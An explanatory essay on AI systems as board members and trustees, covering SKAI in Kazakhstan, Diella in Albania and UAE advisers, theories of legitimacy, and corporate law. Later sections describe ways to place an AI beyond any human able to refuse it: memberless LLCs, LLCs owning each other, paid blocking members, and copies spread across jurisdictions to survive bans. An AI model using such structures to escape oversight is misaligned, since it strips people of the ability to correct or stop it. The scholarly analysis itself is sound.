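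The regulator also said that an "independent" director must have professional judgement and bear personal and fiduciary responsibility. This complicates the claim that people on a mixed board keep the responsibility. They do keep it, but they no longer have all the votes. If an AI casts the deciding vote for a bad decision, the people who also voted for the decision can be held to account, but the AI can't.

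Kazakh law forbids directors to delegate their functions, so Ospanov asks who would sign SKAI's absentee ballots. If an employee of the fund signs one, that employee may be exercising a director's vote without having been elected. The same may be true of whoever chooses the documents SKAI reads and configures it for the meeting.

Very few people can challenge the fund's board decisions in court. A shareholder may do so if a decision breaks the law and infringes the shareholder's or the company's interests, but the fund's only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI. A director may challenge an improper decision after missing the meeting or voting against it, but the fund's directors nearly always vote in favour. QAMS's members can hold shares in the fund's listed subsidiaries but not in the fund itself, so the association asked the Prosecutor General for a legal assessment instead.

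In the meantime, investors face uncertainty. Ospanov advises those doing business with the group to consider asking for written promises of compensation in case a court invalidates a decision in which SKAI took part. This drawback comes entirely from giving SKAI a seat, since nobody would need such a promise if it were only an adviser.

### After the regulator's reply

The fund kept SKAI on the board. In May 2026 the country's stock exchange, KASE, announced a new human director in *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026). KASE counted "eight people" on the board, including SKAI and seven humans.

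The fund's documents give conflicting descriptions of SKAI. In 2025 the fund told the stock exchange that SKAI had joined as an independent director. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, in the fund's later sustainability report, lists SKAI as a member but counts only four independent directors, all human. Samruk-Kazyna's *Information on Compliance/Non-Compliance with the Code of Corporate Governance* mentions no AI member, only "a system based on artificial intelligence technologies" that the board has used since September 2025. This last description is the easiest to reconcile with the law, because a board may use any software it likes.

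The government's account of an August 2026 board meeting, *Olzhas Bektenov chairs Samruk-Kazyna Board of Directors meeting* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2026), does not mention SKAI. SKAI may still have been present, but the novelty had evidently worn off. Zhakupov reported that revenue, operating earnings and net profit were all ahead of plan.

On 11 November the security service detained Zhakupov and the head of the national railway on suspicion of corruption, according to Zakon.kz's *КНБ заявил о задержании руководителей "Самрук-Қазына" и КТЖ* (2026). The service has not disclosed details, and nothing public connects the case with SKAI. On 1 December the government appointed a new chief executive, Zhenis Kassymbek, and Tokayev told a meeting that people had come to associate the fund with bureaucracy, inefficiency and corruption. He called the boards of its portfolio companies sinecures.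 He also cited state auditors' finding that when the fund missed a goal, it deleted the goal from its development plan, according to Zakon.kz's *Изначальные цели создания "Самрук-Қазына" не были достигнуты* (2026).

Blaming SKAI for much of this would be unfair, because many of the problems predate it, the portfolio companies have their own boards, and no court has tested the allegations against Zhakupov. But SKAI's sponsors promised more transparency and less human influence, and the president's account of the fund a year later gives no sign of either. This may be partly because a board member, human or artificial, mostly sees what managers put in the board papers, and managers seldom disclose there that a deal is corrupt.

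An AI that had all the earlier plans could list the deleted goals in seconds, but it would miss them if it compared only this year's plan with this year's results. If SKAI has the documents that the fund describes, it should be good at this job, and it doesn't need a vote to do it.

Tokayev wants the fund to lead in adopting AI, but he also warned that AI must not become a toy, according to Aq Zhaiyq's *Работу руководства «Самрук-Қазына» проверят до 31 марта 2027 года по поручению Токаева*. He was talking about the economy in general, not SKAI. The government must assess the fund's management by 31 March 2027.

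Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* sets a target for the fund to make up to 70% of its decisions with AI support within two years. The target measures how much people use the software, so the fund could meet it without making better decisions.

### Advisory seats in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has chosen to let AI advise but not vote. In an early example from business, International Holding Company, an investment group listed in Abu Dhabi, created the post of board observer for an AI called Aiden Insight, made by the local technology company G42. According to Ospanov, Aiden follows the discussion live, picks out the main themes and offers data and recommendations. Observers attend board meetings but don't normally vote, so the post avoids the question of whether software can be a director.

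The federal government then announced a similar plan on a much larger scale. In June 2025 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said that a National AI System would join the Cabinet and the boards of federal bodies and government companies as an advisory member from January 2026. The government also plans to move half of its services and operations to AI agents.

These announcements describe where AI will sit and how much work it will do. They don't show whether any board has decided anything differently or better. A ministry could count the boards that have the system or the services that agents now run, but neither count would measure the quality of the decisions.

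The two plans might also work badly together. If AI agents run a service and an AI adviser reports on it to the board, the human members could have no separate source of information, particularly if both systems use the same underlying model and so miss the same problems. A mistake by the shared adviser, like a supplier's bias, would also affect every board at once.

### Diella in Albania

Albania's AI, Diella, began in 2025 as a virtual assistant on the government's website for public services, where it helped people find documents. In September of that year, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a cabinet member that would take charge of public tenders, and promised that the tenders would become completely free of corruption. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating the virtual minister and keeping it working.

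This job suits software better than SKAI's does, because a tender office makes many small decisions under published criteria, while a director on a holding company's board makes a few large ones on which reasonable people can disagree. But a lot of cheating happens before any bid arrives. An official can write the specification so that only one company meets it, or rival bidders can agree among themselves who will win. Even a system that scored every bid correctly would then award the contract to the company the cheating was meant to favor.

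Opposition politicians called the arrangement unconstitutional. The Constitutional Court gave its decision on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. A constitutional ruling can't establish whether Diella makes tenders cleaner. That would require comparing tenders Diella handled with similar ones officials handled, looking at how many attracted only one bidder, how far the winning price fell below the official estimate, and how often a losing bidder complained and won. Albania could publish these figures, and because there are so many tenders, a large effect should show up fairly quickly.

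### Evidence that an AI member improved a decision

Boards are harder to study than tenders. How often an AI member agrees or disagrees with the majority can't show whether it improved a decision, because a system that voted "no" more often might be wrong more often. Showing an improvement requires knowing how the board would have decided without the AI.

One way to test whether the AI makes a difference is to have the trustees vote twice. Before they see the AI's conclusion on the furnace, each trustee records a provisional vote and a reason, and the AI files its conclusion at the same time. The trustees then read it, argue and vote again. If four of the six favoured closure beforehand and only two do afterwards, and the minutes show that they changed their minds because of the AI's figures on lost port traffic, the AI has made a difference, though possibly for the worse. If no vote ever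 changes, the trust doesn't need to pay for an AI member.

It takes time to tell whether the change was for the better, and even then nobody can know what would have happened to the furnace under the other decision. Forecasts are easier to score. Suppose the AI puts the chance that the repair will go over budget at 80%, a trustee puts it at 40%, and it does. The Brier score, a standard measure, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event that occurs as 1. The AI scores 0.04 and the trustee 0.36, and lower is better. One forecast proves little, but after a hundred the trust would know whose forecasts were more reliable. It still would not know whether the AI weighs jobs against income sensibly, because that judgment isn't a forecast.

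In a stricter test, the board would draw lots to decide which items the AI sees, and later compare how the two groups of decisions turned out. But even if the AI raised the share of decisions that turn out well from 60% to 70%, a large improvement, a trial would need about 350 decisions in each group to have a good chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standards. Samruk-Kazyna's board considered 79 items in 2025, so the trial would take about nine years, and the fund would presumably have replaced SKAI several times by then. The Emirates, with one system advising many boards, could gather enough decisions much sooner.

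A cheaper method is to give the system the proposals for a fund's past projects and ask it to predict which ones would run late or lose money. The current SKAI would be poorly suited to this test because it has already read the board's later decisions and may know how the projects turned out. The fund would need a version that had seen nothing after the date of each proposal. It could also put deliberate mistakes into new papers and compare how many the AI and the human directors catch. Samruk-Kazyna could start with the procurement figures from October 2025 and see whether SKAI flags the 414 contracts.

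## The case that people must hold public office

Suppose the region ran all of those tests and the AI forecast costs more accurately than the trustees, caught more of the planted mistakes, and made more decisions that turned out well. Some people would still refuse it a vote. They hold that a seat on a public body gives its holder power over others, and that skill in using power doesn't give anyone a right to it. Philosophers call that right legitimacy.

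Among people, being able to do a job well doesn't confer the authority to do it. A retired judge in the public gallery may know the law better than the judge on the bench, but can't pass sentence. A candidate who narrowly lost an election might have made the better mayor. Albania's opposition attacked Diella on constitutional grounds, which don't depend on how well it scores bids.

Forecasting skill alone cannot settle whether to close the furnace. Suppose closing it would save the trust $60 million a year, cost the port and the utility $35 million a year in lost business, and end 500 jobs. The trust would be $25 million a year better off, or $50,000 for each job lost. The decision then depends on whether keeping one of those jobs is worth more than $50,000 a year to the region. Even an AI that got every forecast right would have no better claim than anyone else to answer that question.

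### Danaher's argument from opacity

The philosopher David Estlund sets out a serious opposing argument, which he rejects. The argument is that some public decisions are better than others, and some people are better at finding the good ones. If good outcomes are what make a decision legitimate, those people should rule. Estlund calls rule by such people "epistocracy" and objects that power must be justified by reasons that the people subject to it can understand.

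Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), applies the same objection to computers. An "algocracy" is a system of government in which algorithms gather and organise the information used to make decisions, and so limit what the people in the system can do. Danaher argues that a legitimate procedure must let people take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by making both harder.

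Danaher argues that understanding matters even when the results are good, because procedure counts as well as results. Someone who cared only about results could justify cruelty to witnesses whenever it produced more accurate verdicts, and someone who cared only about procedure would have to accept a respectful process that reliably ended in bad decisions. The claim that people must hold public office is therefore less absolute than it looks, because a large enough improvement in results could outweigh some loss of understanding.

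Danaher argues that taxpayers must be able to examine and criticise the factors a system uses to pick out likely tax evaders, though they needn't follow every calculation. By that standard, residents who knew only that the AI "maximises the region's welfare" would know too little about the furnace. They would also need to know roughly what value it put on a job.

Danaher shows how understanding gets lost by describing Amazon warehouses where an algorithm puts each new item wherever there is a free shelf. The workers know this saves space, but they can't find anything unless the algorithm plots a route for them. Danaher expects something similar in government, for several reasons. Companies and agencies keep their systems secret. Machine-learning systems develop their own rules from data, and their programmers often can't say why they produced a given result. Each system also depends on others,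 so even an expert who understood one of them might not understand the whole.

A government could insist on systems that people can interpret, but Danaher warns that this may sacrifice some of the advantage that made the systems attractive. Any resident could check a rule such as "close every plant that loses money three years running", but a trust satisfied with that rule would not need an AI. Danaher says only that such trade-offs seem to exist, and the amount of accuracy lost by using a simple rule will vary from problem to problem.

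Human review has a similar drawback, because few citizens could review a complicated system themselves. They would have to trust experts, and Estlund's problem would return. Danaher also considers giving everyone a personal AI assistant to explain the other systems. In the human-computer chess teams of the time, a top player's tendency to second-guess the computer could be a disadvantage. A resident who relied on an assistant without second-guessing it would be deferring to the assistant instead of to the other systems.

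Some parts of Danaher's argument have held up better than others. He was mainly worried about data-mining systems, many of which produce a score without reasons. A language model could write ten clear pages on why the furnace should close, and a resident's own chatbot could summarize them in one. But even if those were the model's real reasons, being able to read them would not give residents any part in the decision.

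The argument also does not establish that only humans should hold office. Danaher does not recommend dismantling these systems. They can find tax evaders that an understaffed agency would miss, and the legal scholar Tal Zarsky has argued that they could protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, though Danaher does not endorse this because programmers can build the same bias into the software. But the argument also applies to AI that only advises. If an AI adviser chose which figures the seven trustees saw, residents could question all seven and might still not find out why the furnace closed.

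### What Lazar thinks the powerful must explain

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and beliefs without their being able to do the same in return. Anyone who holds power must justify what they use it for, how they use it, and why they are entitled to use it at all. Good results can justify only what it is used for. Justifying how it is used requires rules that people know in advance, the same treatment for like cases, and some means of challenging decisions and eventually replacing whoever makes them. In government, being entitled to use power requires authorisation by the people governed. Lazar denies that competence can replace this authorisation, even in someone who also follows the proper procedures. People have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator.

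Lazar then argues that people must be able to check that these conditions hold. In one example, a town uses a computer to choose 100 litter constables at random, tells only those chosen, and keeps no record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up rubbish you didn't drop. The constable can't prove the appointment, and you have no other way to check it. Lazar thinks the town has tried and failed to give the constables authority, because authority consists partly in other people's reasonable belief that somebody conferred it.

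People can check a decision without tracing it through the inner workings of a neural network. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system sent thousands of debt notices to people who had supposedly received too much in benefits. The public needed to learn that the system averaged people's incomes when it should not have, which takes one sentence to explain.

Residents would want to know what value the AI put on a job at the furnace and whether its cost figures came from the managers who wanted the closure. They would also want to know how close the decision was. The AI would close the furnace if it valued a job at $49,000 a year and keep it open at $51,000. Residents would also need a record of who chose the system and on whose authority.

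Lazar thinks the powerful owe these explanations to the whole political community, not only to the people a decision hurts, so others besides the steelworkers would be entitled to ask for them. This also means a trust need not publish everything. If it were negotiating the sale of the port, it could explain its reasoning privately to the residents' elected representatives, much as Lazar would have an army explain its use of AI to a civilian oversight body.

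One objection is that people take medicines that work even when nobody knows why they work. Lazar replies that medicine has clinical trials, and doctors whose interests are mostly the same as their patients'. The region can't run a trial on its only steelworks. Another objection is that people often invent explanations after the fact. That may be true of private motives, but an institution can still show the evidence it used, the procedure it followed and the rationale it had in front of it when it decided.

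An AI could show those things too, and Lazar says that such explanations are already technically possible. So this argument doesn't by itself exclude an AI trustee. If the residents voted for one, could inspect its reasons, and could withdraw their consent, it would meet most of Lazar's conditions and would probably do better than a human board that met in secret.

### Equal standing

The further reason might be equality. When one person has power over another, they are no longer equals in that respect. Lazar thinks democratic control restores much of this equality because, although officials have power over us in a particular decision, we set the limits on their power and can replace them.

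One could go further than Lazar and argue that residents governed by an AI lose something even if it governs them well, because they no longer take turns governing one another. Unlike an AI, a human trustee lives under the trust's decisions, pays the same electricity bill as the neighbours, will one day go back to being an ordinary resident, and holds a seat that any of the 2 million residents could in principle have had.

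Lazar describes someone who makes every decision by horoscope and, by luck, does very well. That person is less in charge of their own life than someone who makes the same choices and understands why those choices are right. A region that followed an AI's decisions without understanding them would be in a similar position, however prosperous it became.

If software made the policy, some people would still have power over others, because somebody makes the software and somebody adjusts it. This answers the objection that inequality is a relation between people, not between people and computers, so citizens would all be equally excluded from making policy and thus more equal than they are now. Lazar gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts have used in decisions about whether to hold people before trial. The head of the company that owned it could affect cases in dozens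 of jurisdictions by telling the engineers to adopt one definition of fairness instead of another. In the region, whoever set the value of a job at $49,000 would have the same kind of power, and residents might not even know that person's name.

### Sætra's magical decision box

In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, Sætra (2020) asks whether a society should use policymaking software that really did come from nowhere. The society finds a box that accepts goals and limits and produces policies. Rigorous tests show that it does much better than human experts, and nobody has found a major error, but nobody can work out how it reasons.

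Sætra's case for letting AI choose some policies has three premises: politics should first settle a society's fundamental values, the society should then adopt whichever policies serve those values best, and AI is better than people at finding such policies in certain technical and economic matters. Sætra assumes the third premise and says that the argument is void until it comes true. The question is whether there would still be an objection if it did.

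Sætra considers five objections to government by AI. The first is that people need politics in order to flourish, as Aristotle is often read as saying, but most people take little part in it now. The second is that computers must never make decisions affecting human wellbeing, a rule that would also forbid brake assist in cars. The third is that people couldn't follow the AI's reasoning, but politicians don't follow their economists' calculations either, and judge them by results. The fourth is that people might refuse to accept a government in which they had no part. They could help to design the system, though, as people did in the WeBuildAI project, where a food-donation service became more efficient and its decisions seemed fairer. The fifth is that it is unclear who to blame when the AI does harm. Sætra would blame the makers of the system or a human council that oversees it.

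These replies vary in quality. Brake assist does not choose the car's destination. It can be judged by results because it has an excellent record in tests, but a steelworks closes only once, so there is no similar record by which to judge the decision to close it.

The objection about acceptance is a prediction about public opinion, so a survey could test it if respondents knew whether the AI would advise or decide, and about what. But a survey could not answer Danaher's objection, because people can be content with a system they cannot check.

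Sætra would not fully trust any AI system made by people, and does not support handing everything over to one. Sætra argues that people must keep control of society's goals, a council must supervise the system, and people must be able to take over if it fails. For example, machine-learning models trained on normal behaviour went wrong when behaviour changed during the Covid-19 pandemic.

The plan depends on separating goals from means. This looks easy for the furnace, since the residents could vote that keeping a job is worth $45,000 a year, and the AI would do the sums and close the furnace. But the next proposal might be a port extension that creates 300 jobs and sends diesel fumes over a school, and the residents haven't voted on how to weigh jobs against children's health. Either they vote again each time, or the AI works out for itself what they would want and so begins to choose the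 goals. Sætra accepts that technical questions are political too. But the plan is harder to apply to a public trust, because managers already handle most of the technical questions and the trustees deal largely with the others.

### Judges, central bankers and trustees

Sætra's best point is that modern states already give a great deal of power to unelected experts whose reasoning few people can follow. Danaher anticipated this, and answered that deferring to experts is a compromise we should give up if we can, and that data-mining may widen the gap between experts and everyone else. Sætra replies that an AI government need not be ideal, and that it would be an improvement if it made policy more efficient and left the rest of political life as it was.

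How much else would change depends on which experts the AI replaced. In many countries judges are unelected and write for other lawyers, but they publish their reasons, a higher court can overrule them, and a legislature that dislikes the result can usually change the law. A central bank's forecasting models are harder to follow than most judgments, but elected politicians typically set the bank's goal and choose its governor for a fixed term, and the governor has to defend interest-rate decisions to them. In both cases a citizen can trace the expert's power back to somebody the voters chose. Replacing the judge or the governor with an AI would change less than the phrase "rule by machine" suggests if the publication, appeals and hearings continued, but it would change a great deal if they stopped because people assumed the AI was too capable to need them.

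Danish foundation boards pick their own members and answer to few people. A government run this way would fail Lazar's test. Opponents of AI trustees must say either that these boards also lack legitimacy, or that they don't need the kind of legitimacy that governments do. Most would probably say the latter, arguing that a foundation is private.

### A founder's charity and a citizens' fund

Suppose one industrialist had owned the utility, the port and the steelworks, and had left them to a charity for medical research with an AI as its only trustee. The residents would never have owned these companies, and the industrialist could have sold or left them to anyone. A laboratory that the AI turned down for a grant would have had no right to the money. The claim that people must hold office therefore has little force for decisions about grants. It has some, because charities often receive tax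 relief in return for serving the public, and the public can reasonably attach conditions.

The trust that holds the same companies for the region's residents is different because it uses their assets and acts in their name. Lazar argues that people who do this represent us, so we share responsibility for what they do and are entitled to their reasons. No founder gave away a fortune to create this trust, so a founder's wishes can't authorize an AI trustee. The residents or their representatives would have to choose one knowingly and be able to reverse that choice.

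The 500 steelworkers would lose their jobs whether or not a charity owned their employer, and Lazar would not exempt the charity from the standards merely because it is private. The standards apply to some degree wherever the stakes are as high as they are with a state and someone uses power to govern, which means setting and enforcing an institution's rules. Lazar's own examples include social media companies that police speech. Closing a furnace is a borderline case, because it is a serious use of power, but nobody thinks private employers hold public office when they close plants.

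The power utility is a harder case for the charity. Suppose electricity runs short in a cold winter, and the utility board, which the AI appointed, cuts off the poorest districts first. Residents can't switch to another supplier. Lazar points out that agreeing to a company's terms means little when there is no reasonable alternative, so the residents' contracts would not give the charity the authority it lacked. The charity would be governing when it decided whose heating goes off, and the case for human office-holders would be nearly as strong as it is for the residents' fund.

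Citizens may have little authority over publicly owned industry even before an AI joins its board. Voters had never chosen who held the seat that SKAI took on Samruk-Kazyna's board. The objection that the public did not choose SKAI applies equally to the board's human members.

### Human control and human office

Several recent statements call for people to stay in charge of AI, which is slightly different from allowing only people to hold office. On 30 November 2026 the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester Compact", under which people could tell when an AI was going wrong and step in. He is also seeking human control "at every level" of AI development, according to the Associated Press' *UK's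 Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

Burnham said that elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future, which is close to Lazar's point about authorisation, though Burnham was chiefly worried about AI that builds its own successors and did not discuss who should sit on boards. Seven human trustees might not satisfy the principle of human control if they approved whatever their software recommended, and an AI trustee might satisfy it if the residents could dismiss it at short notice.

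Microsoft's draft code of conduct bears more directly on whether AI could hold public office. The *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which Microsoft AI published in September 2026, would keep AI subordinate to people. Microsoft's models would have to accept interruption, correction and shutdown, and could not set their own goals or go beyond their assigned task, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms*. Microsoft would give up some capability or autonomy to preserve human control. The company also rejects legal personhood for AI, as The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* reports. Microsoft opened the draft to public consultation for six weeks and plans to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

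A model that followed this code would make a good adviser but an odd trustee, because trustees have to decide what a vague purpose requires and sometimes have to refuse the people who appointed them. As trustee, a model that always accepted correction would keep the furnace open until after the election if a minister told it to.

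## Whether the law allows an AI to be a trustee or director

Even if the region's residents voted for an AI trustee, they would need a lawful way to appoint it. Almost no jurisdiction allows a direct appointment, because the law treats software as property and requires a trustee or director to be a natural or legal person. There may be several indirect ways to do it, but lawyers disagree about which ones courts would uphold.

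### Solum's three stages

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, the US law professor Solum (1992) imagined an AI becoming a trustee in stages. At first, a program helps a human trustee run many simple trusts. It buys shares, pays the beneficiaries and files the tax returns, while the human makes the investment decisions and checks that the program has followed the terms of each trust. Later, the program becomes the better investor, and people who set up trusts start instructing their trustees to follow its advice. A single trustee now looks after thousands of trusts, signs what the program prepares, and gets involved only when something unusual happens, such as a lawsuit. Finally, someone sets up a trust without a human trustee, perhaps to save the fee, or because human trustees sometimes steal, or lose money by overriding the program.

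The law could accommodate the middle stage fairly easily. Trustees have a duty not to let someone else run the trust, but the founder can waive this duty, and a court might regard the program as a tool or as part of the trust's terms. US courts used to ask whether a delegated task was merely "ministerial". More recently they have asked whether delegating it is normal business practice, so each trustee who relies on AI makes it a little easier for others to do the same.

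US trust law allows human beings, governments and corporations to be trustees. A corporation isn't human, but human directors run it, so the fact that corporations can be trustees doesn't settle whether an AI program could be one.

One objection is that an AI could not take responsibility for its mistakes. A trustee who invests carelessly has to make up the loss, and an AI has no money. Solum replied that an AI could buy insurance, possibly for less than a human would pay. But insurance may not cover deliberate wrongdoing, and nobody can send a program to jail. Solum answered that if punishment is meant to deter theft, a program that can't steal doesn't need it. Punishment may also exist to give wrongdoers what they deserve, or to teach the public what the office demands, and Solum conceded that these aims fit a program badly. However, corporations may be trustees, and it is not clear that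 they can deserve punishment either.

The other objection is that an AI would lack judgment. Suppose a trust's terms require the trustee to buy bonds issued by Imperial Russia. Solum imagined the program buying more of them after the revolution, at much lower prices. An AI trustee would also have to be fair both to a beneficiary who needs extra income now and to another who will inherit the capital. If somebody sued, it would have to know when to settle and when its own lawyers were running up the bill.

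A founder could avoid many of these problems by keeping the terms simple or naming a human to take over in an emergency. (Solum did not think naming a human would make that person the "real" trustee, since the AI might run thousands of trusts for years without calling on anyone.) But Solum found no legal category of trustee who may handle only simple trusts. So the law would not allow AIs to be trustees unless at least some of them could handle new situations, questions of fairness and lawsuits, and Solum thought it should not allow an AI that would abandon the trust if it faced an unexpected lawsuit.

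One of Solum's two sets of replies is more convincing now than when he wrote, and the other is less so. A current language model would detect an event like the Russian Revolution and could write a sensible memo on whether to settle a lawsuit. But Solum's reply about theft assumed a program that did only what its designers intended. He noted in passing that a sufficiently intelligent AI might commit a crime on its own initiative, for instance by trading on inside information. Arbel and colleagues describe AI agents with goals that nobody chose, which are more like that exception than like the program Solum assumed.

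Solum also set aside charitable trusts whose trustees must make complex judgments, such as which opera or ballet company deserves a grant. The region's trust has more in common with these than with a family's share portfolio. Courts rarely second-guess human trustees on such judgments. If they deferred as much to an AI, a bad AI trustee could stay in office for a long time without breaking any rule.

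### Who may hold the office

Company law is usually stricter than trust law about who may serve.

| Body | Who may govern it |
|---|---|
| Delaware corporation | Directors must be natural persons, though the company's charter may depart from management by a board |
| California non-profit corporation | Directors must be natural persons |
| UK company | At least one director must be a natural person |
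| Charity in England and Wales | The "persons" who have general control of its administration, including companies |
| German limited company (GmbH) | Directors must be natural persons |
| Swiss stock corporation | Directors must be natural persons |
| Swiss foundation | At least three trustees, all natural persons |

The Delaware rules are in section 141 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, and the English definition of a charity trustee is in the Charities Act 2011. The table's entries for UK, German and Swiss companies and the Swiss foundation are based on *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, which describes the law as of 2017.

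None of these rules allows software itself to serve. English charity law is the most permissive, but it defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an AI is neither. A company controlled by an AI might qualify, however. It might also be able to sit on a UK company's board if another director were human. Parliament passed a ban on corporate directors in 2015, but it had not come into force when Bayern and colleagues wrote.

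### Doing the work without the title

An AI can do much of a director's work without legally being a director. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, notes that a Hong Kong venture capital firm announced in 2014 that it had appointed a program called Vital to its board. The appointment had no effect under Hong Kong law, and the firm's managing partner later conceded that Vital was treated as an observer. Human directors may delegate some of their work to such a program, but in most places they remain ultimately responsible for managing the company.

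Under Swiss law, a board that properly delegates management to human managers is liable only if it was careless in choosing, instructing or monitoring them. Bayern and colleagues warn that Swiss courts might not extend this protection to a board that delegates to an AI. The directors could then be liable for the AI's decisions as if the decisions were their own.

Under such a rule, the region's seven trustees would have a strong reason to study the AI's forecast before they let it close the furnace. But that reason disappears if somebody else agrees to cover their losses. A shareholder in a Swiss company can promise this to a director, who might then be content to let the software run the business.

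An AI could also control a company through human directors who follow its orders. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) describes a trade in "nominee" directors, who lend their names to companies and do as they are told. Records from four tax havens list two people as directors of more than 4,000 companies each. Directors must by law act in what they believe to be the company's best interests, so obeying orders is a breach of duty, but LoPucki considers the practice common and effective. An AI that controlled a majority of a company's votes could therefore hire compliant directors and replace any who disobeyed, and the public register would show an ordinary human board.

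### Bayern's ownerless company

All of these arrangements leave a human somewhere who could, in principle, refuse. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, defends a way to remove that person. It uses the limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible US business form. An LLC's owners are called members, and a private contract called an operating agreement sets out how the company makes decisions. The method has four steps:

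1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement that commits it to doing whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software, and any machine it needs, to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, so the LLC has no members.

The LLC, not the software, is the legal person, and it can own a house, sign contracts and sue. But the software makes the LLC's decisions, and no member remains who could amend the operating agreement. LoPucki calls such a legal person an algorithmic entity. The software need not be very intelligent. It could just rent out online storage, although it would need a way to hire a lawyer, since a company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default.

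The last step is the controversial one, because LLC laws commonly dissolve a company that has run out of members. The uniform act on which more than twenty states base their laws allows 90 days without members. New York allows 180 days "or such other period" as the operating agreement provides, as Bayern notes in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*. Bayern argues that these limits are default rules, which apply only if the founder hasn't chosen something else. This is explicit in New York's law, and the uniform act doesn't include the 90-day limit in its list of dissolution rules that an operating agreement can't change. The founder can therefore remove the time limit, or set a very long one, before leaving.

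Bayern's main critic, Matthew Scherer, points out that New York defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". On this view, an LLC that loses its last member stops being an LLC. Bayern replies that a general definition can't override a section that expressly provides for a period without members. Virginia lets people form an LLC that has no members yet, and sets no default deadline for a memberless LLC to find one. Dissolution only starts the winding-up of a company, which may last years, and software could manage that too.

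Scherer also expects judges to reject the scheme as absurd. Bayern asks what they would order instead. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours learn who owns it. Returning the house to the seller, who has already been paid, would make little sense. The neighbours have not obviously suffered a legal wrong either.

Bayern has a good case on the wording of the statutes. It is harder to predict how judges would rule, and Chesterman calls the interpretation "somewhat tortured". Legislators allowed memberless LLCs mainly so that lawyers could keep companies "on the shelf" until a client needed one, whereas Bayern's company is never supposed to have an owner again. The house is also an easy example because nobody has been hurt. A judge hearing from 500 dismissed steelworkers would have more reason to look for a flaw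 in the operating agreement.

If the last step failed, a founder could make two LLCs each the only member of the other, so that neither was ever without a member. Or the founder could pay 1,000 strangers to become members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 of them to promise to vote no. Eleven refusals would block a change, so the members would have no real power.

LoPucki doubts that a memberless LLC is valid but accepts that a pair of LLCs owning each other would work. LoPucki also tried the idea with a corporation, which Bayern had thought impossible because directors must be natural persons. Delaware lets a corporation's charter provide for management by something other than a board, so LoPucki formed BA 230 Corporation, whose charter says it has no board and is managed by an LLC. The state accepted the filing, but this is only modest evidence that the arrangement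 is valid, because the filing office did not have to hear arguments against it.

Other countries' laws offer fewer openings. A German limited company can continue without any members, at least for a transitional period. One of the main objections to allowing this is that nobody is left to make decisions, and Bayern and colleagues observe that an AI could make them. But the company would still need a human director. They see more room in the UK's limited liability partnership, which needs two members but no board. Both members can be companies, and their agreement could provide that an AI's decisions count as the partnership's own.

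### LoPucki's case for a ban, and why it may fail

Bayern sees few drawbacks in ownerless companies, because a single cooperative human can already let software run a company. LoPucki thinks removing the human makes the company more dangerous, because even an unscrupulous owner has limits and may fear prison or the disapproval of friends, neither of which would deter an algorithm. An algorithm can also copy itself. If an entity had copies in ten jurisdictions, each with a 90% chance of banning it, one copy would survive on average. If the decisions were independent, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one copy survived.

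Software can already do damage without a company, for instance by locking up people's data and demanding a ransom, but it would have trouble spending the money. A company would give it a legal identity it could use to open bank accounts, rent property and hire people. LoPucki therefore expects algorithmic entities to have their greatest advantage in crime.

A government that wanted to ban companies controlled by algorithms would face competition from other governments. A business can incorporate almost anywhere and operate almost anywhere else, and the law of the place where it incorporated still governs its internal affairs. Governments earn fees from incorporation, and company fees and taxes made up more than a quarter of Delaware's budget in the mid-2000s. If one government prohibited control by algorithm, founders could incorporate elsewhere, and that government would lose revenue for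 little benefit.

Enforcement would also be difficult, because governments often don't know who controls the companies they charter. LoPucki cites an experiment in which researchers requested anonymous companies from 3,773 firms that set up companies for clients, across 181 countries. Almost half did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. LoPucki thought a US bill requiring companies to report their real owners had little chance of passing. Congress passed such a law in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting.

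These concerns are greatest for a business that operates mainly online. The region's trust could move its registration abroad, but it could not move the furnace or the port. The local government could make human control a condition of the licence to supply electricity, even if the trust's new country of registration did not require it. Copying would not help the AI much either, because a copy would have no port of its own.

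### Foundations and purpose trusts

Bayern's method takes four steps because an LLC starts with an owner who has to be removed. A foundation has no owner, so a founder who wants to put an algorithm in charge can skip that removal. LoPucki suggests that some founders may want this, because charities often fail to carry out their donors' instructions and software might follow them more closely. But software might also keep carrying out a founder's racial prejudices after the founder has died.

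The obstacle to an AI running a foundation is the requirement for a human board. Bayern and colleagues imagine a wealthy founder who wants to preserve a record of the internet forever and doesn't trust people to do it. Swiss law would probably allow a foundation with that purpose, because the archive would benefit the public. It might not allow one that existed only to keep an AI running, since nobody would benefit. But even the archive foundation would need three human trustees, and a government authority would supervise it permanently. A California non-profit corporation also needs human directors, although it doesn't need members.

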